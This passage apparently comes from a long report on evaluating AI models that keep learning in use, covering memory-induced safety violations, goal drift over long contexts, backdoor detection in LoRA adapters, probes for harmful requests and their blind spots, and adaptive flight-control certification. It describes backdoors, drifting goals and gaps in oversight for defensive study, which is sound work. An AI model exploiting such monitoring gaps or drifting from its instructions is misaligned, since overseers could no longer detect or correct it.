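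To separate the two causes, the researchers saved the assistant's memory after every 200 messages or other tasks and gave each saved state the same 40 requests, without adding them to the memory. They counted a violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content came from the memory. In two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, the violation rate generally rose as the history grew. It reached about 30 to 50 per cent for designs that search widely through old material, but stayed around 10 to 20 per cent for one that favours recent material.

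Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran their stress tests on requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run, so these rates do not estimate how often ordinary requests would fail. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The counting rule also leaves out cases in which memory made an answer safer, so it measures the harm that memory adds, not its net effect.

The order of events mattered less than their content. The rise persisted in several memory designs after the history was fully shuffled, although it shrank substantially in one that stores memories in a tree. Testers have far fewer histories to cover where order has little effect, but they can't assume that order has little effect on a matrix state. In the earlier delta-rule example, swapping the first two writes would have left the state at (1, 0) instead of (0.64, −0.48).

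*Position* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from rewards, argues that a thoroughly tested fixed model is not a safe alternative either, because it gets worse or needs people to intervene as the world changes. A frozen control can test this objection too, because it shows whether the updating model does better or worse than the fixed one on the same day.

#### Standard updates and version checks

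A tester can apply the same batch of updates to every model and then repeat the safety tests. Tests of a released model provably can't certify its behaviour after an update, and this method gets around that limit only for the chosen batch. For example, Bakman and colleagues' fragile Llama would have passed if the batch had been maths problems, but failed if the batch had been the instructions used to build the model. A developer who knows the standard batch could also train a model to withstand that batch and little else.

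For systems that release successive versions, *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of requests that have different outcomes in consecutive versions:

D = P(outcome in version t ≠ outcome in version t + 1)

The outcome is a broad category, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. Suppose an update makes a model answer 15 of 1,000 requests that it used to refuse, and refuse 15 that it used to answer. The refusal rate has not changed, but D is 3 per cent, and the testers know which 30 requests to inspect. D stays the same if an answer changes from harmless to harmful, because both count as answering, so *RADE* pairs D with a score for the content of each answer. It also recommends adding fresh requests to the fixed set.

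A service should not test an update's safety with the same scores it used to choose that update. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* calls for an independent evaluation of each successor. If a service tries ten updates and keeps the one with the best score, that score is probably too high, because luck is likely to have contributed to it.

#### Snapshots from deployment

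Snapshots of models in use have real histories, including the chains that testers can't easily invent. But a test may find a failure only after it has caused harm. With weekly tests, a failure that begins at a random moment runs for an average of three and a half days before the next test, which may miss it. Redwood Research warns in its essay that repeated audits take substantial resources and that the audit team may already be busy with the next model.

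A service can reduce the exposure by releasing an update to a few users first. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, recommends testing an update on a fixed set of scenarios before releasing it gradually, and keeping a saved version to return to. It also warns that a successful adaptation does not show that the model is still safe.

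#### Worst cases and long runs

Searching for the worst history can uncover a failure that random sampling would almost never reach. OpenAI's researchers note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. But a search can't show how often users will encounter the failure, and a search that finds nothing may only have missed the histories that cause one. Results may also not carry over between models, as Le Mercier and colleagues found when they moved from Mamba to Mamba-2.

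Some failures appear only in long runs. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the updating model and its control stayed close over the first 16,000 tokens, the length used in earlier tests, and diverged much later. Only some histories caused large damage. When the researchers gave saved text to other copies of the model, learning from the last passages raised the loss by an average of 0.75 nats, but the median increase was only 0.006. All the increases above 0.5 nats came from 4 of the 24 source texts. A tester who picked three of the 24 at random would have had a 56 per cent chance of missing all four.

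*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports a similar gap between agents' results on short and long tests. Most of the models it tested did extremely well on single-turn benchmarks, but many drifted from their goals under pressure from a long context. The paper recommends simulating long tasks before release.

Several public benchmarks from 2026 test agents with accumulated memory, but their histories are short or scripted. *MemRiskBench* (2026) has 120 scripted episodes, scored by fixed rules instead of a language-model judge, and does not yet cover real environments. The invented histories in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) run from about 3,000 to 15,000 tokens, much shorter than a typical context window by the paper's own account. *PersistBench*, part of the public test collection Inspect Evals, checks whether a model uses stored memories when they help, and whether those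 memories intrude on unrelated subjects or make the model sycophantic. These benchmarks test systems that store and retrieve memories, so good results would not show that a model's behaviour stays the same when its weights change.

### Test results with an expiry date

Developers usually publish their test results in a model card or system card when they release a model. Chan compares these cards to nutrition labels and notes that the EU AI Act and the US government's AI risk framework require or recommend them. However, the cards describe only the model at release.

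How often a developer would need to test depends on the number of models, how often they update and the size of each update. In one of Chan's hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day, far too many to put through the test suites that developers now run before a release.

Chan therefore calls for tests that are practical to run often and that models don't learn to game. One candidate is metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model treats related inputs consistently. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer, which helps when learning is supposed to change the answers. But a model that complies with a harmful request in every wording would pass, so metamorphic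 testing can't replace a test for harm.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that evaluation reports state how long their results remain valid and what should trigger a new test. Luo and colleagues' data show how a tester might set such a limit. A run of 16,000 tokens without a gap supports a result for sessions of that length, but not for sessions of 128,000 tokens.

The Oxford essay also proposes drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation whenever a model moves too far from its tested state. Distance between weights would be a poor measure of this drift. In Luo and colleagues' smallest model, the weights moved least when the model learned from its own text, although this damaged its predictions most. They moved 60 per cent further when it learned from a frozen copy's text, which did little harm, and about twice as far when it learned from human writing, which improved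 its predictions. A bound between the first two distances would have passed the damaged model and flagged the improved one. Bounds on changes in behaviour, such as *RADE*'s D, avoid this problem, but calculating them requires new tests.

Another of the essay's proposals is continuous certification, in which regulators would monitor a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. The essay acknowledges that none of these proposals is fully developed. It also suggests inspecting the model's internals after each batch of updates to check that the mechanisms behind its refusals are intact. Such checks might find damage before the model's answers change, but researchers do not yet have mature methods for tracking these mechanisms as a model learns.

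## Reading what a memory state contains

Suppose a user tells an assistant never to pay an invoice without asking first. Many messages later, an auditor wants to know whether the model's recurrent state still holds that rule. The auditor could ask whether anyone can recover the rule from the state's numbers (encoding) and whether changing those numbers would change how the model acts (causation). Neither answer shows whether an auditor who didn't know what to look for would notice something dangerous, such as a missing rule or a new tendency to ignore rules (detection). Researchers have made progress on encoding and causation, but not yet on detection.

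### Why a matrix is harder to read than a list of tokens

An auditor can at least tell which word each stored entry in an attention layer came from, but a recurrent layer puts every write into the same numbers. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models that *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares, each recurrent layer's main state has 262,144 numbers, however much text the model has processed.

Without a list of the keys, a reader can't tell whether a value returned by the memory was stored there or comes from overlap between keys. The small delta-rule memory from earlier ended as (1, −0.48). The key (1, 0) returns 1, the value the layer stored there, but the key (0.8, 0.6) returns 0.8 − 0.288 = 0.512 even though the layer never wrote anything there.

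If researchers know what the keys stand for, they can make the matrix readable. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026), small Mamba models learned to recall pairs of symbols, such as a letter and a digit. The resulting state looked like random numbers. Multiplying it on both sides by matrices computed from the model's weights produced a table with a row for every possible value and a column for every possible key. The pattern in the table closely matched the pairs in the text.

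Koren and colleagues also worked out how overlap limits such a memory. For a single question about one of F stored facts,

chance of correct recall ≈ Φ(√(N·D / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

Here V is the number of symbols in the vocabulary, D is the length of the vector for each symbol, N is the width of the state, and Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal distribution. With V = 1,024, D = 64 and N = 16, the formula gives a 97 per cent chance of recall for 16 facts and 44 per cent for 64. Recall falls because each fact adds noise to the others, although all of them are still in the matrix.

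The readable table came from a simplified one-layer model without gates, trained on a single task. In a full language model, earlier layers mix each token with its context before it is written to memory, so an auditor has no ready list of keys to try. Layers that use a small inner network as their memory may be even harder to read, because they have no single matrix to project. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) argues that one common family of these layers is a form of linear attention. If so, some tools for reading matrix states may also work on that family.

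### Probes and lenses

Many tools for reading transformers also work on recurrent models, but most of these tools read the residual stream instead of the recurrent state. The residual stream is the vector for the current token, which each layer reads and adds to.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, fine-tuned versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions containing the name Alice and tested them on hard questions containing Bob. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best probe scored 0.78 at identifying the correct answers, compared with 0.75 for the same method on a similar transformer. The model's internal activity therefore contained some information about the right answer even when its output was wrong.

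Evidence that the two architectures represent concepts in the same way is weaker. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* that 99.98 per cent of the features they found in a small Mamba model closely matched a feature in a small transformer. But they chose the threshold for a match after seeing the scores, and even the best pair overlapped by only 41 per cent.

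Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, applied a lens to the recurrent state itself. A lens translates internal activity into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. To build theirs, they calculated how small changes in the state affect the model's final layer and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. They tested the lens on problems with a known intermediate step. For example, a model asked which country borders the state that contains the Space Needle might first identify Seattle.

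As Mamba-2 read that question, the state lens ranked Seattle first in one of the model's middle layers from the end of the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 words in every layer partway through the question and returned only at the end. An auditor who read only the residual stream in between would have missed it.

The state lens beat the residual lens on all six kinds of problem with Mamba-2. It scored 0.80 on arithmetic, against 0.46 for the residual lens, but only 0.10 on poetry. A score of 1 would mean that the lens always ranked the intermediate concept first. The state lens can also miss a concept that the model appears to use. When the researchers asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is emerald, the model correctly answered 5, but "May" never entered the state lens's top 100. A word's absence from a lens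 is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

### Rebuilding the text from the state

Researchers can also find out what a state encodes by trying to recover the original text from it. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* describes a system in which a pretrained Mamba model reads a passage and passes its final state to a second copy trained to reproduce the passage. The models ranged from 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

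With the smallest model, the rebuilt text scored 98.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the original for 4-token passages, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. Larger models generally did better on long passages. Numbers were lost more often than any other part of speech. In news text, the reconstructions left out 50.8 per cent of them with the smallest model and 22.7 per cent with the largest. Names of organisations and text in African American Vernacular English were also reconstructed less accurately than average. The kinds of words Mamba tended to lose were often rare in its training data.

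An instruction such as "never spend more than 500 dollars" depends on the kind of detail that was lost most often. An auditor also couldn't rely on the rebuilt text, because the second copy is a language model and can fill gaps with plausible words. In one example it turned 42 into 57. A word missing from the rebuilt text might still be encoded in the state, in a form the second copy had not learned to read.

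Some details never properly enter the state. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, gave two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a name to look for, followed by a phone book. The models could have ignored every other entry, but they did badly on long phone books. Adding one word to mark the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy. In a version of the task with professions instead of phone numbers, probes recovered the right profession from the state more reliably when the entry was marked.

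The difference came from the gates, the numbers that set how strongly each token changes the state. When the researchers copied the gate values for about ten tokens from a marked run into an unmarked one, accuracy rose almost to the marked level. Copying them in the other direction removed the advantage. In the unmarked runs, many layers had set their gates before the model had identified the entry as important. A rule given early in a conversation could have the same problem if its importance becomes clear only later.

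### The effect of a single write

A model may not use all the information that researchers can decode from its state. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the state and see what happens. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) did this for individual writes in the Gated DeltaNet layers of a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters.

Young's WriteSAE is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of pieces and describes each example as a sum of a few of them. The pieces in most sparse autoencoders are vectors, but each piece in WriteSAE is a column multiplied by a row. A Gated DeltaNet write has the same rank-one shape, so a learned piece can replace a real write. At 4,851 positions in three layers, Young replaced the model's own write with the best-fitting learned piece and let the model continue. At 92.4 per cent of the positions, the model's prediction stayed closer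 to the original than when Young deleted the write.

However, doing better than deletion is a weak test. The table shows how far the prediction typically moved after each change, where 0 means no movement.

| Layer | Learned piece | Write deleted | Random piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

In layer 9, the learned piece avoided most of the disturbance that deletion caused. In the other two, it avoided less than a third.

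Young also derived a formula for how a write affects a later prediction. Suppose someone adds a small piece, v multiplied by wᵀ, to the state, and the model then reads n more tokens. The change in the score that the model gives to some next word is roughly

(g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ) × (w · q) × (v · u)

The g's are the layer's decay factors for the n tokens, and q is the query it now uses to read the state. The vector u is the direction in the layer's output that favours the word. w · q measures how well the query matches the place where the piece is stored, and v · u measures how strongly the stored content favours the word.

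With w · q = 0.5 and v · u = 2, the piece would raise the word's score by 1 immediately, multiplying its odds by 2.7. After 100 tokens, the earlier decay factor of 0.99 would leave 37 per cent of the piece, which would raise the score by 0.37 and multiply the odds by 1.4. If w · q is zero, the piece has no effect on the prediction, however recent it is. A piece could therefore have no effect in any test and still affect a later answer when a query matches it. An auditor would need to know the future queries as well as the state to predict the piece's effects.

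The formula leaves out the delta rule's corrections to old entries, so it works best when later keys barely overlap with w. For eight learned pieces in one part of layer 9, it typically explained 98 per cent of the variation in the measured effects. It was much less accurate for directions that Young chose in order to promote particular words. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall in 84.6 per cent of 2,000 trials, but its predictions of the size of the change had a correlation of only 0.16 with the measurements. It also failed on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and on Mamba-2.

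When Young retrained the learned dictionary from different random starting points, fewer than 1 per cent of its pieces closely matched from one run to the next. An auditor who identified a worrying piece might not find it in a newly trained dictionary. The pieces also resembled the model's real writes less closely in larger models. The typical similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.26 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.15 at 4 billion and 0.085 at 27 billion.

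In the 4-billion-parameter model, inserting a piece from the learned dictionary did better than deletion at 48 per cent of 600 positions, which is no better than chance. Yet this dictionary reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller model's dictionary did. A tool can therefore reconstruct a state accurately without capturing what the individual writes do.

### Swapping memories between conversations

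*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tests what attention and recurrent memory each contribute to an answer in nine hybrid models. Each model read a context. The researchers then kept either its attention cache (the stored keys and values) or its recurrent state, cleared the other, and asked a question.

Each context contained a small dictionary, a list, an instruction to answer only in a certain language, or a persona such as a pirate or a detective. With only the recurrent state, no model returned the right dictionary value, and only one found the list item, in 2 per cent of cases. With only the attention cache, the models usually found the dictionary value and the list item, but most ignored the language instruction and the persona.

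In a second experiment, the researchers gave each of nine models the attention cache from one conversation and the recurrent state from another. The conversations had different dictionaries and language instructions. The value in the answer always came from the conversation that supplied the cache, while the language usually came from the one that supplied the state.

The table gives results as percentages. The last column shows how often an answer's value followed the cache while its language followed the state.

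| Model | Dictionary, cache only | Language, state only | Language, cache only | Persona, state only | Persona, cache only | Swap, both as described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89 | 70 | 1 | 49 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94 | 62 | 1 | 63 | 8 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99 | 83 | 8 | 66 | 31 | 95–96 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 64 | 79 | 1 | 28 | 6 | 99 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99 | 61 | 5 | 25 | 29 | 87–89 |
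| Falcon-H1-34B | 85 | 41 | 25 | 18 | 33 | 71–72 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 94 | 77 | 0 | 80 | 14 | 98–100 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 99 | 72 | 1 | 94 | 8 | 94–96 |
| Jamba2-3B | 77 | 55 | 7 | 75 | 36 | 90–92 |

With both memories intact, every model except Jamba2 scored at least 99 per cent on the dictionary and 92 per cent on language. Persona scores ranged from 69 to 99 per cent.

The split does not hold in every model: in the two larger Falcon models, the persona survived slightly better in the cache than in the state, and the largest followed the state's language in only about 72 per cent of swaps. Clearing a memory also puts a model in a condition that did not occur in training, so some of the failures may come from the disruption itself. The swap is better evidence in this respect because both memories come from real conversations.

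Paulo and colleagues had seen a similar effect in RWKV, a purely recurrent model. They subtracted the state after an instruction to write in English from the state after an instruction to write in French, then added half the difference to the state just before the model generated a story. The model generated the story in French.

The state also seems to keep the gist of a text better than its exact words. Afendulev and colleagues gave models lists of related words, such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and asked whether "sleep" was among them. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes for 87 per cent of related words that weren't on the list, and for 10 per cent of unrelated ones. With both memories, it made no such mistakes. An auditor who found traces of a subject in a state therefore couldn't be sure that the conversation had mentioned it.

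Recurrent layers still help with exact facts by helping attention find them. In *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B answered questions about a dictionary of eight entries. The researchers took the output of one group of recurrent layers at the last token of one prompt and inserted it at the same point in a second prompt, which had the same dictionary but asked about a different entry. In 99 per cent of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question, so the recurrent layers had determined what attention looked up.

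The two findings are compatible. Afendulev and colleagues cleared the state left by the context, but the recurrent layers then processed the question normally and could build a new state from it. Zeng and colleagues changed what those layers produced after processing the question.

### What an auditor misses in the transcript

A model may not be following an instruction in its transcript, even if it can repeat that instruction. In the cache-only tests, Afendulev and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B which language it was supposed to use. With only its attention cache, it gave the right name, in English, 90 per cent of the time, but it used that language for only 1 per cent of ordinary questions. Asking a model to state its rules is therefore a poor test of whether it will obey them.

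This also gives less reason to expect attention layers to protect a restriction after other text has overwritten the recurrent state. The model might stop asking before it pays even if its attention layers still hold the words "ask before paying". Nobody has tested this with restrictions or refusals, which may behave differently from the choice of answer language. In Paulo and colleagues' smaller models, steering the residual stream had little or no effect on refusals. With a text memory, an auditor could at least check that the software had loaded the rule.

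The swaps point to another failure that a transcript would not show. When a service reuses saved recurrent states, a software fault could attach the wrong one to a conversation. The model might then answer in a language or manner that nothing in the transcript explains. Rerunning the transcript from the beginning would not reproduce the problem, because the model would build the correct state.

Restoring the saved state avoids that problem only if the software uses it. Afendulev and colleagues found that most public implementations of hybrid layers ignore a restored state, without an error message, when the next text arrives as a block instead of one token at a time. In one model, replacing the state with zeros did not change the output scores until the researchers fed in the text token by token. They recommend running this check on every model before trusting any result. Without it, an auditor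 could conclude that a state was harmless when the model had never used it.

### Comparing an adapter with its starting point

A session adapter is easier to inspect in one respect, because its product AB starts at zero and so its later value is the entire change to the weights. Several methods analyse such changes, though researchers developed them for ordinary fine-tuning.

One approach splits a weight change into rank-one matrices of different strengths that add up to the whole change. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that adapters with a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, concentrate their change in a few of the strongest matrices. Its detector calculates five statistics for each of four kinds of attention matrix. It separated poisoned adapters from harmless ones in three model architectures without running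 the models. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) uses similar measurements to identify the kind of training that produced a change.

Another approach trains the model to describe the change in words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned many copies of a model, then trained a second adapter to answer questions about how each copy differed from the original. With that adapter added, a fine-tuned copy can answer questions such as what topic it was trained on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found evidence of training on a narrow subject by comparing the internal activity of the original and fine-tuned models instead of their weights.

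Session adapters may be harder to judge. A rank-four adapter's change to each matrix has at most four components, so it will look concentrated whether or not it is harmful. The changes are also small. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that one training step with an adapter moved a half-billion-parameter model about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning, and that 16 steps moved it about 1,400 times less. Such small changes are hard to detect from a model's outputs, so an outside auditor would benefit from access to the adapter. A provider would also need to test these methods on adapters from real sessions, where most changes reflect what the user talked about.

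### Looking for danger in a state

Probes can detect harmful content in transformers. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small classifiers on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and scored 99, 83 and 84 out of 100 on three public datasets. Such a probe classifies the text the model is processing, so it might miss a dangerous recurrent state while the current message is harmless.

High scores on familiar data can also be misleading. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes meant to detect malicious requests and found that their accuracy dropped severely on unfamiliar kinds of data. When the requests were rewritten to remove the harmful meaning but keep their structure, the models' internal activity still resembled that for the malicious ones, which suggests that the probes had learned patterns of wording.

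*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) reports the nearest result for recurrent models, a classifier that reads the outputs of Mamba layers and flags tokens designed to erase the model's memory. In a test on 2,483 résumés, it scored 95.9 out of 100 at identifying individual tokens. The classifier detects a known kind of attack as the text arrives, but it doesn't examine the resulting state for a harmful tendency.

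No study has yet shown that anyone can find a harmful disposition in a recurrent state. To test whether this is possible, researchers could let a model read many different conversations, save the state after each one, and measure how often the model then fulfils harmful requests. They could train a detector to predict this from some of the states and test it on states from unfamiliar kinds of conversation. They would also need to compare the detector with a classifier that reads only the transcripts. If the classifier predicted harmful responses equally well, auditors would gain nothing from reading the state.

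## How engineers certify controllers that adapt in use

Aviation engineers have worked since the 1950s with machines that change their own parameters during use. They have mostly limited how far those parameters can move and added a simpler system that can take over, rather than trying to predict a machine's behaviour by reading the parameters.

A flight controller compares an aircraft's motion with the motion the pilot asked for, then moves the rudder, tail or other control surfaces to reduce the difference. Its gain sets how strongly it reacts. With a gain of 0.5, a difference of 2 degrees per second moves the surface by 1 degree. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly, and if it is too high, the controller overcorrects in one direction and then the other, with growing swings.

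The right gain depends on the aircraft's speed and altitude. At high altitude a large movement of the tail has almost no effect, while in dense air at high speed a small one has a large effect. Most aircraft therefore use a precomputed table of gains for each speed and altitude. An adaptive controller works out the gain during flight. Designers wanted adaptive controllers because such controllers need less data about the aircraft beforehand and might keep a damaged aircraft flying when no table covers the damage.

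### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. After its release from a B-52 bomber, it could climb above 350,000 feet and glide home. The pressure of the oncoming air ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

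The MH-96 raised its gain until the control system began to oscillate slightly, a sign that it was close to instability. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the rule as

y = |filtered control signal| − threshold

The filter passes only the frequencies at which instability should appear. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative. The controller therefore measures stability only indirectly, through the size of one signal that usually indicates it.

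The system flew 65 times and worked well on most flights. On re-entry it damped swings earlier than the fixed-gain controllers in the other two aircraft. It also compensated for changes to the airframe, including half an inch of experimental coating on one side of the tail, but this compensation removed cues pilots relied on. For example, the nose no longer dropped as the aircraft slowed, which made landings feel unnatural.

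The gain was often wrong, usually without consequence. Slack in the mechanical linkages delayed the oscillation that should have lowered the gain, and electrical noise or sharp stick movements could lower it when the aircraft needed high gain. But NASA also describes flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large commands had driven the electronics to their limits, which hid any small oscillation in the signal. The gain changer therefore detected no oscillation and raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

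The same problem occurred on the aircraft's last flight, which Major Michael Adams piloted on 15 November 1967. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in the motor of an experiment starts to disturb the electrical system |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports that he is in a spin |
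| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The adaptive controller starts to swing the control surfaces to their limits at full speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The accident on X-15 Flight 3-65 killed Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

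An onboard experiment, not the adaptive controller, started the accident. NASA (2015) explains that designers accepted the experiment for all flights because it had flown at lower altitudes without trouble. Its motor arced in thin air. The disturbance left Adams without reliable control, and he probably confused the two modes of one of his main instruments. Ground staff saw signs of malfunction but kept telling him that he was doing well. Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground staff had aborted it.

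The controller, the MH-96, began to oscillate, and 17 seconds later the resulting loads broke the airframe. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate at high gain, and the pilot was supposed to switch it off when he took manual control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air. This fallback depended on an overloaded pilot remembering a switch, and Adams apparently forgot.

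Jeb Orr, who worked on the later review, told NASA that designers relying only on simulation might have missed the dangerous oscillation. The reviewers explained it with an older pencil-and-paper method that predicts when a system with limits and slack will oscillate.

### What a stability proof covers

After the X-15, adaptive control researchers turned to designs whose stability they could prove. They usually prove it by finding a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that measures how far the system is from where it should be, and then showing that this quantity can never increase.

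Let x be an aircraft's pitch rate, u the controller's command and r the pilot's request. A prime marks a rate of change. Suppose

x′ = ax + u

where nobody knows the number a. If a is positive, any small disturbance grows unless the controller opposes it. The designer wants the aircraft to behave like a reference model,

xₘ′ = −xₘ + r

and uses the command u = −kx + r. If k were a + 1, the aircraft would follow the model exactly. Since a is unknown, the controller adjusts k as it flies. With the error e = x − xₘ and a learning rate g, the update rule is

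k′ = g e x

Substituting the command into the first equation and subtracting the second gives

e′ = −e − (k − a − 1)x

Now take

V = e²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2g)

Its rate of change is

V′ = −e² − (k − a − 1)xe + (k − a − 1)ex = −e²

The designer chose this update rule because it cancels the two terms that contain the unknown a. V can never rise and neither of its parts can be negative, so the starting value of V limits how large the error and the gain can become. If the pilot's requests are also bounded, a further step shows that the error shrinks to zero.

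The proof doesn't show that k reaches the right value, or that the error stays small while k adapts. Suppose a = 2 and the pilot requests nothing, so r and xₘ are zero. The aircraft starts with a disturbance of x = 1 and a gain of k = 0. Then (k − 2)² + gx² stays constant, so we can calculate the results exactly.

| Learning rate g | Largest error | Final gain k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 4.24 |
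| 100 | 1.02 | 12.2 |

Neither run ends at the ideal gain of 3. With slow learning, the error more than doubles before it shrinks, which would destroy an airframe that breaks at an error of 2, even though the proof is correct. Fast learning keeps the error small but leaves the gain at four times the ideal.

A high gain is harmless in these equations but not in a real aircraft, where commands take time to reach the control surfaces. If there are two successive lags of a tenth of a second each, the aircraft is stable only for gains between 2 and 12.8. The gain in the second run stops just below 12.8.

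Sensor noise can then push the gain over the stability limit. When the pilot requests nothing, the update is g times the square of the measured pitch rate. A square is never negative, so noise never lowers the gain. If noise keeps the average square at 0.01, the slow learner's gain rises by 0.01 a second, from 4.24 to 12.8 in about 14 minutes. Each update is tiny, and the aircraft flies well until shortly before it becomes unstable.

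In 1985, Charles Rohrs and colleagues made it well known that adaptive controllers with complete stability proofs can still become unstable. In their simulations, this happened when the simulated system had fast dynamics that the designer's model left out and also received certain inputs or small persistent disturbances. The proofs were valid for the model, which no real system matches exactly.

Dydek and colleagues argue that a modern controller would have flown all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights safely. They simulated the electrical disturbance by making one control surface 80 per cent less effective. Their reconstruction of the MH-96 controller lost the aircraft, while a controller with a stability guarantee recovered and completed the manoeuvre. The guarantee covered cases where actuators reach their limits, which the MH-96 had failed to handle.

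The simulation shows only that the new design can handle that particular loss of control, with an automatic program in place of the pilot. The real disturbance made control unreliable for almost three minutes, and Adams was apparently misreading his display. A better controller might have prevented the final oscillation but not the spin.

### A neural network flies an F-15

In 2006, NASA tested a neural network that kept learning in flight on a modified F-15 fighter. The network was meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. An ordinary controller generated most of the control commands, and the network added corrections when the aircraft's response differed from that of a reference model.

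*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a network with 23 adjustable weights, far fewer than a language model has. It used 7 for pitch, 6 for roll and 10 for yaw, and the update rule changed them 80 times a second. One part of the rule moved the weights to reduce the error, and another limited their growth.

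The engineers added two more restraints that address the problems in the worked example. They capped the size of the weights and set a dead zone, a range of small errors that caused no learning. To choose its width, they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and set the threshold at 120 per cent of the errors they saw, so noise alone should rarely change the weights.

*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, cites a proof that the error and the weights stay bounded. The team did not rely on this proof, which covers the learning rule but not faults in the computer that runs it. The network ran on a single computer without a backup, and a software fault could have made it command a full, sustained movement of a control surface.

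The researchers' first safeguard was a monitor that returned the aircraft to its conventional controller whenever the aircraft's motion left a permitted range. In simulation, this was too slow. When the researchers inserted a sudden full pitch command, the monitor acted at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor did not act because the aircraft stayed within the permitted range.

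The team then built a floating limiter, which checked the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It kept a window around the current command, within which the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could move. The window moved slowly, so a command that kept going in one direction soon reached its edge. The limiter then held the command back and stopped the network from learning. If the command stayed at the edge for a tenth to a quarter of a second, depending on the axis, the conventional controller took over. In the pitch test, the limiter held the aircraft to about 2.3 g.

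The team tested the handover as thoroughly as the network. They simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a full command half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. They didn't fly a test if a run put more than 80 per cent of the design load on any part of the airframe, unless further runs with recorded pilot inputs gave a lower load. The jolt from switching the network off also had to be acceptable to pilots, and could not exceed 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

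Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the cockpit settings allowed about 450 test configurations, of which the team tested only a small subset. Engineers on the ground watched the weights during flight, and the computer saved the network's signals for later study. In one evaluation by an engineering pilot, four yaw weights kept growing throughout each test. They stayed small and did little harm, but their growth shows that bounded weights do not always settle at fixed values.

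In flight, two pilots rated the aircraft's handling on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The table shows their ratings for bringing a gunsight onto a turning target, first with the network off and then with it on. Pilot B rated pitch and sideways control separately.

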